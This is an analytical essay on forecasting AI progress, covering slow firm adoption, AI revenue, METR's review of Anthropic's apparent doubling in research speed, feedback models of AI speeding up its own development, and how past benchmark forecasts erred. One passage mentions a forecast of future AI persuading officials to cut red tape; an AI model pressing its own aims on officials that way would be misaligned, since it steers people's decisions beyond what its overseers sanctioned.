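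Old code may limit the gains from AI, much as old factories limited the gains from earlier technology. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimated gain in older repositories was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause of the difference. If it is, the gain should grow as firms replace old systems, which they usually do slowly.

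Few firms are likely to move faster than this one, which put no limit on what developers could spend on AI. He et al. regard its results as an upper bound, yet a doubling on a convenient measure still took most of a year.

### Will more advanced AI spread faster?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI use to keep spreading slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they point to about 50 uses of prediction software in consequential decisions, such as assessing how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

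The AI Futures Project replied in mid-2025 that this argument focuses on the most cautious users, but the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its other main argument is that people can use a chatbot without their institution's approval. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals had no good AI tool for sepsis.

Workers report more AI use than their firms do. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey of small-business workers, in which 19% said that employees had driven adoption and 11% said that management had. But only 6% of those using AI had it automate work with little human involvement. Going around management speeds up adoption but may do little for output, because an employee who can paste a report into a chatbot without permission still can't redesign how the company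 approves reports.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that counting users exaggerates how much people use AI. They cite an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Later evidence fits this view. In November 2025, 41% of workers used it, but only 12% used it daily. But use per person can rise quickly once firms build AI into their work. At He's company, monthly spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

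Their argument about safety is harder to test. Finance is heavily regulated, and 34% of finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, compared with 20% of firms nationally. But a bank that drafts emails with AI counts as a user even if it keeps AI away from lending decisions, so the Census figure can't show whether adoption is slow in high-stakes work.

The AI Futures Project also wrote of its usage figures that "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be." This has been more accurate about the longer trend than about every survey and every month, where it would soon have been wrong. In one series that Mint cites, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025.

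Whether aggressive adopters set the pace depends on what one is forecasting. National output is a sum over all firms, so a few fast adopters barely change it unless they take business from slower ones. The AI Futures Project is more concerned with AI developers, governments and armed forces, and a national average is a poor guide to how they use AI. It also expects future AI to be able to remove obstacles itself, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Surveys of current tools cannot test that prediction. Until such systems exist, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that output changes slowly and the AI Futures Project's view that individuals readily start using AI.

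### How use pays for the next models

Slow adoption can also hold back capability, because customers pay for much of the computing power that developers use. In late 2025, Mint reported a JPMorgan Chase estimate that planned investment would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to be worthwhile, compared with about $50 billion at the time. Revenue would have to grow about 67% a year to reach that level by the end of 2030.

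So far, revenue has grown faster than that. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. Annualised figures scale a recent short period up to a full year, so they exceed these companies' actual yearly sales. Even so, the two companies together were above the roughly $75 billion that the required path implies for late summer. Over a similar period, the share of US firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22%. Most of the new revenue must therefore have come from existing users spending more, from consumers or from abroad. A forecast of AI revenue based on the number of adopters would have been far too low.

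But growth that relies on heavy users is less secure. Spending per developer at He's company rose about 20-fold while output per developer rose 1.7-fold, and no firm can keep increasing its spending like that for long without larger returns. If customers cut back, the effect on AI developers would be delayed. It takes 20 months to go from ordering chips to releasing a model, so a cut in chip orders in mid-2027 would first affect models in early 2029. In the short run, weaker demand might even help researchers, who could use chips that would otherwise serve customers.

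AI developers' own use lags much less. Their staff can work with a model before its release and put any improvement they make straight into the next one. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. AI also had a part in about 90% of pull requests at He's company by then, but developers can use AI to improve their next model without waiting for customers to change how they work, although their researchers still have to check results and run experiments. Slow adoption elsewhere would interrupt this cycle only by limiting revenue, and only once existing orders had arrived and investors were no longer willing to cover the shortfall.

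## Is the recent acceleration a temporary burst or a lasting rate?

AI progress sped up in 2024, and at Anthropic it appears to have sped up again since October 2025. Either speedup could fade when its cause runs out. The more recent one might instead be a single jump in capability, which at first looks much like faster progress.

### A step up or a steeper slope

Anthropic scores its models on an in-house version of the ECI called AECI. It fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and found a rise of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released about two months later, scored 5.8 points above that line. At the old rate, Anthropic would have reached that score about five months after Mythos Preview came out.

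Perhaps something lifted Mythos Preview by 5.8 points, and later models will improve at the old rate from this higher level. Or perhaps Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in October 2025, which would have put its best model 5.7 points above the old line by March. Both explanations fit Mythos Preview equally well, but they soon lead to very different scores:

| Date | Points above the old line after a single step | Points above the old line if the rate doubled in October 2025 |
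|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 13.6 |
| October 2027 | 5.8 | 27.2 |

With a one-time step, a milestone that was four years away in October 2025 would arrive five months sooner, while a lasting doubling of the rate would bring it two years sooner.

Since scores don't fall exactly on a line, it takes time to see which path they are following. Suppose a developer finishes five models at even intervals, and their scores typically miss the true trend by 2 points. If the models span six months, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±16 points a year, which is more than Anthropic's former rate. If they span a year, it is about ±8 points a year. Forecasters can also fool themselves by choosing the date of the change after seeing the scores, because a few good models in a row will then look like a new trend.

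### The speed-up of 2024

The earlier acceleration has lasted too long to be a single step. If it had been one, growth in the best ECI score would have returned to its previous rate of 8 points a year, but it averaged 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026. By then, the best public model was roughly 17 points above the pre-April 2024 trend.

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, as most of the speed-up was in programming and mathematics. The timing fits less well, since OpenAI released its first preview of o1 in September 2024, five months after Epoch's date for the speed-up. But few leading models appear each year, so Epoch's estimate could easily be off by a few months.

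Even a growth rate that has held for two years may be temporary. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, when the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning ends. That prediction could still come true.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could show

In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind competitors. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Third, models might be learning general skills that make ever longer tasks easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the speed of progress had tripled. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible.

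His evidence for an unusually large training run was that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, it used about five times as much compute. Training compute usually grows fourfold a year, so an increase of that size would normally take about 14 months. A developer can increase capability this way but can't repeat the increase a few months later.

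The score of Claude Opus 4.7, a cheaper model that Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, supports this explanation. It was only about 1 point above the old trend line, which is within the normal scatter. If Anthropic had suddenly found much better training methods, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless its training began too early to use them.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic was catching up with other developers. Mythos Preview was well above the trend for Anthropic's own models, but when outside analysts converted its score to Epoch's scale, it was roughly on the trend for models from all developers. Todd first took this for a disagreement between two indices. A reader replied that both comparisons used the same scores from Anthropic and differed only in which other models they included.

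If one company overtakes another, an industry-wide trend can steepen without any company speeding up. Todd suspected this was happening to revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, their combined revenue went from growing 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. The same could happen to the best ECI score if a company that improves faster takes the lead.

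As a test, Todd used Mythos Preview's AECI score to predict its 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about six hours. METR measured three to four hours, well above Claude Opus 4.6's roughly one hour but below his prediction. One model's result, measured near the limit of METR's tasks, is not enough to show whether the acceleration will last.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff gathered better evidence inside Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. METR staff also saw data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

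The newer unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that capability jumped once, at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter thezvi that someone looking only at public models could argue for that view. According to The Indian Express, three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

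Press accounts give several different figures for the acceleration, which measure different things:

| Estimate | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth |
| – | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under alternative choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | – | The comparison when it includes models from all developers |
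| About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 | METR's judgement of the true acceleration on well-specified tasks |

The 95% interval assumes that METR chose the right method of analysis. Other methods widen the range, and a value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's conclusion of "about 2" is a judgement that also draws on interviews and confidential data. Some members of the team disagreed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

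The all-developer figure is the most important reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why it is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that growth was 20% below normal, the same recent scores would show an acceleration of 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

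METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the year's acceleration, so an unusually large training run may explain Mythos Preview but probably not the acceleration as a whole. Training compute still contributed to progress because it kept growing. The finding doesn't cover the compute Anthropic uses to run AI agents for its researchers, which METR tracked separately.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, an 80% share means it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers but may soon contribute more on its own.

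METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

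The redactions matter more for a long-range forecast than for measuring the past year. The AECI estimate is public, but most of the evidence about what caused the acceleration and how long it might last is redacted.

METR's access revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's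 July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

She starts from effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. For the growth rate of effective compute to double, the growth rate of efficiency must therefore be multiplied by:

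2 + (growth rate of training compute / growth rate of efficiency)

If training compute and efficiency were growing equally fast before, efficiency now has to grow three times as fast as it did. If training compute was growing half as fast as efficiency, efficiency has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

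Next, she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for research, so that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute stays on its old path, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives an uplift of four- to ninefold at the start of the acceleration.

Finally, researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas faster. After several months, they need even more help to keep up the same pace, so Cotra suggests that today's uplift is around tenfold. She means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

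Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This matches Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) found that experienced programmers in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although according to Todd they believed it had made them faster. A later METR experiment gave some evidence of a speed-up, but many developers now use several AI agents at once, which makes their time hard to measure.

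Other estimates from 2026 vary widely. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the labour uplift at about 1.55-fold, while Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. It estimated that a true fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress 1.75-fold. By Redwood's estimate, doubling the speed of progress would therefore take a smaller labour uplift than by Cotra's.

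Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) of METR concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in research, eight times as much code doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

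### Why a fixed uplift produces only a burst

Cotra also points out that the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster rate. The ideas equation shows why, once it includes research labour L:

growth rate of A = k × (L^½ × E^½)^λ / A^b

Suppose that λ and b are both 1, compute has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. AI then makes researchers ten times as fast overnight, and the uplift never grows again:

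| Time since the uplift | Efficiency compared with no uplift | Growth rate of efficiency compared with before | Growth rate of effective compute compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.0 times | 3.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 2.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 years | 2.9 times | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| Long run | 3.2 times | the same | the same |

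The overall rate of progress doubles at first, but most of the acceleration is gone within six months. Efficiency eventually reaches 3.2 times (the square root of ten) what it would have been, which is about one year of progress at threefold a year. A forecaster who projected the rate from the first few weeks over five years would expect five extra years of progress instead of less than one.

Under these assumptions, a tenfold uplift raises average progress over the first year to only about 1.4 times its old rate. That isn't enough to explain a full year at twice the old rate. Either Anthropic's uplift is larger, the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than assumed, or the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate.

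The doubled rate can last if the uplift keeps growing. Effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year (4 × 3), so it would have to grow 144-fold. Better algorithms would have to provide an additional factor of 12 each year. How much extra labour this takes depends on λ/b, which is lower when ideas get harder to find more quickly:

| λ/b | Lasting gain in efficiency from a fixed tenfold uplift | Yearly growth in uplift needed to keep progress at twice its old rate | Lasting rate of progress if uplift grows tenfold a year |
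|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 144-fold | 1.5 times the old rate |
| 1.5 | 5.6 times | 27-fold | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 10 times | 12-fold | 1.9 times |

With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth rates used here imply a λ/b of about 1.2. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers estimated an average uplift of 2.5-fold in February 2026. The figure of 12 in October would mean their uplift has been growing about tenfold a year. Taken at face value, this growth would support a lasting rate somewhat below twice the old one. But if the polls overstated uplift by different factors in February and October, the growth rate is wrong too.

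The uplift also can't grow tenfold a year for long without much more computing power to run the AI systems that provide it. After three years it would be a thousand times as large.

### How strong is the feedback?

In reality, the uplift grows because the models get better. Suppose each unit of progress makes researchers productive enough to add a further fraction r of a unit. The extra progress leads to more progress in turn, and the total rate settles at:

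rate of progress = rate without feedback / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that rate, so an acceleration can last without running away. If r reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite rate, and progress keeps speeding up even without growth in outside inputs. The acceleration can also end if r falls as researchers run out of tasks that AI can help with.

Naam argued in September that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the formula above, this corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which would mean AI is speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%. METR's central figures imply that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 60%, from 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate, which gives an r of about 0.4. At the low end of METR's range, if progress is 1.3 times the old rate and AI still accounts for 80% of the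 increase, r is just under 0.2, close to Naam's higher value. At the high end, r is just over 0.5.

These values are based on the assumption that the current rate will last. If part of the acceleration is a temporary burst from a recent jump in uplift, r is lower.

Naam wrote before METR published its assessment, and relied partly on OpenAI's data about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam also noted that Anthropic reported no cases of AI completing research tasks fully on its own. This is good evidence against AI replacing researchers soon, but it doesn't rule out the large acceleration METR describes, which comes from AI assisting researchers. Naam's broader warning still applies, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and is less sure about messier work.

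Anthropic's September document on Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. This is lower than the figure METR gave six weeks later, but it is a minimum, so the two don't conflict. An outside check in the same document was much more limited than the later assessment. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks.

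METR's staff hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found a large acceleration because it was looking for one, but it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require r to rise to about 1 or higher. METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight leaves this possible, but a lower r would also produce one year of faster growth. Economists are also studying whether such feedback could make acceleration self-sustaining. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models this question.

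### Observations that would tell them apart

The next year of AECI scores should be much more informative than the last few months. If Anthropic's old rate was 13.6 points a year and its new one is 1.9 times as high, the possibilities look like this:

| | Rise in AECI from October 2026 to October 2027 | What happens to labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | Falls back towards 14 points | Levels off |
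| Lasting rate | About 26 points | Keeps growing at a steady percentage rate |
| Compounding growth | Well above 26 points (49 if the rate rises 1.9-fold again) | Grows by a larger percentage each year |

With five models spread over the year and scores that scatter by 2 points, the interval would be ±8 points, which is usually narrow enough to tell these apart. Six months would not be enough. The tasks would also have to be ones that the best models don't already complete almost perfectly, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to near-perfect scores.

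The acceleration should show up in public models later, as developers release their internal ones. If release delays stay about the same and the best public ECI score still rises only 14 points a year through 2027, Anthropic's acceleration was probably a temporary burst, the result of catching up, or a gain on tasks that Epoch's index gives little weight. If OpenAI and Google also speed up, catching up becomes a much less likely explanation.

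Labour uplift needs a better measure than opinion polls. A developer could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with this year's AI tools and teams with last year's, then compare how long they take. Such experiments are hard to run well. METR's results became unreliable partly because it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. A company could avoid this problem by assigning the projects to its own staff, although some researchers might have to work with worse tools for weeks.

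Evidence from outside the companies would help too. In August, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records don't depend on benchmarks or self-reported productivity, but they include discoveries by people with access to very different models.

The most direct test of algorithmic progress is still to train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute. If the yearly efficiency gain stays at its new level after uplift has stopped growing, the ideas equation is too pessimistic. If the gain shrinks as soon as uplift levels off, the acceleration was a burst. A developer could publish the size of the gain without describing the methods behind it, which would reveal much less to competitors than the evidence Anthropic redacted.

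## How have past forecasts of AI progress gone wrong?

It will take another year or so to see whether Anthropic's acceleration lasts. But many earlier forecasts of AI progress have already reached their deadlines, and comparing them with what happened shows which mistakes are common. Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks and looked no more than three years ahead. Forecasts about jobs, driving or human-level AI usually have later deadlines, so far fewer of them can be checked yet.

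### One year ahead

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. About 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, close to their forecast for 2025.

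Their MMLU forecast was also far off. They slightly underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos and slightly overestimated it on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can still recognise images that have been subtly altered to fool it.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that a single model, Minerva, raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. Missing this one-off jump explains nearly all of the forecasters' first-year error of 38 points. They also underestimated the rate of progress in the second year, when the score rose by 19 points and they had expected about 8. By June 2023 the score was 69.6%, 49 points above their forecast of 21%. By this count, the missed jump caused about three-quarters of the error and the underestimated rate about a quarter.

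In Hypermind's second round, held in summer 2022, the median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the methods behind two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%, so researchers could probably have beaten the forecast without any new ideas. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, about 14 points above the forecast. Combining existing methods would account for only about 2 of those points, and Steinhardt attributes most of the gain to larger scale.

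Forecasters can do better after a surprise like Minerva. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and too pessimistic about MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Most of the reasons Steinhardt gave for expecting improvement also held up, though he forgot that newer models would train on more data. He acknowledges that two questions are very little evidence of skill.

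### Up to three years ahead

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records across many subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

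| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four failures are related, because someone who expects language models in general to improve slowly will be too pessimistic on all four questions. Some superforecasters also underestimated how capable models already were. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, though Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva.

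Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. Combining participants' forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but still not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. This is weaker support for extrapolating AI trends than it seems, because the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and energy, where many quantities changed slowly. MATH scores changed so quickly that predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

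Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It was 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because such scores would suggest dangerous hacking abilities.

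The group forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, which was 7 points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems could explain the shortfall. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the expected solutions might have struggled to score much above 84%.

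The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. FRI concludes that experts were substantially underestimating progress.

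The forecast was certainly too low, but the result is weaker evidence of how far off it was. A reader pointed out that the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. At the time of the survey, the leading models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the best individual score much more than it raised the number of problems solved by at least one model.

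The panel's forecast of time horizons matched the old rate of doubling every seven months, whether or not the experts calculated it that way. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, while a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

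### Informed individuals, too fast and too slow

People who follow AI closely have made errors in both directions, sometimes within a year. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought 50% time horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon that month was about two and a quarter hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but that this could reflect a one-time bump from o3.

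Greenblatt then corrected for having been too optimistic. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and he expected time horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years. Growth at that rate from GPT-5's horizon would have reached just under five hours by February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Part of the difference comes from METR's switch to newer tasks, but his revised forecast was still too pessimistic, at least for the next six months.

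On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that this forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

Cotra's reason was the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach 32 hours by December, which is above her original median. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 68 hours. Starting instead from 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's interval for the model, the same two rates give 14 and 30 hours, one below her median and one above. Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. The model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some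 of the time. METR may never be able to score her forecast as she stated it, because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

Cotra also made ten predictions about specific tasks, such as organising a wedding or beating a video game. In August she scored them, with help from AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. AI systems had solved every problem in that year's olympiad, including the hardest, which she had given an 80% chance of being solved by December. Progress in games was a little ahead, while video and logistics were roughly on track. She had given a 20% chance to an AI organising a 100-guest wedding on its own. None had done so, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party.

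She estimates that milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Several people had told her in January that she was probably too bullish.

| Made, and due | What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021, for June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low | Missed step |
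| August 2021, for June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low | Unclear |
| August 2021, for June 2022 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high | Rate too high |
| August 2021, for June 2022 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low | Rate slightly too low |
| Summer 2022, for June 2023 | MMLU, Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | 14 points too low | Mostly rate, with a small missed lag |
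| 2022, for July 2025 | Olympiad gold | 2.3% to 8.6% chance | Achieved | Given a low chance | Probably a missed step (reasoning models) |
| Start of 2025, for August 2025 | 50% time horizon | 8 hours plausible | 2.25 hours | 3.6 times too high | Expected too large a step |
| Start of 2025, for end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | Possibly faulty tests |
| Start of 2025, for end of 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Rate too low |
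| Start of 2025, for end of 2025 | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | Rate too low |
| Late 2025, for 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low | Unclear, with only 15 problems |
| January 2026, for end of 2026 | 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 12 hours in February | Not yet known | Rate probably too low |
| Spring 2026, for end of 2026 | 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Not yet known | Rate probably too low |

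### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating all coding in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concludes that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the progress predicted for the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

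The single percentage combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew almost exactly as it did in a typical simulation that reached full coding automation in early 2027. It grew only two-thirds as fast as on a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error.

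The scenario scored worst on its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to AI Futures Project, the scenario assumed too high a speed-up for early 2025 because METR had not yet published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. By late 2025, the speed-up was roughly what the group had assumed for early 2025. One of the forecasters explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflects this correction to the starting level and is much weaker evidence about the rate of change.

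A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a scenario has AI making research 1.3 times as fast at first and 1.5 times as fast a year later, when the true figures are 1.1 and 1.3. The speed-up has grown by 0.2, as predicted, but it has only reached the scenario's starting point, so its measured pace is zero.

When the group repeated the exercise in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group had dropped some older predictions on which the scenario had been too fast, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new figure doesn't show that reality had caught up. The scenario's largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become as a public issue. The group also found no sign that China had combined its AI projects, as the scenario had described for mid-2026. The group is grading its own work,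 but it publishes the individual predictions so that others can check them.

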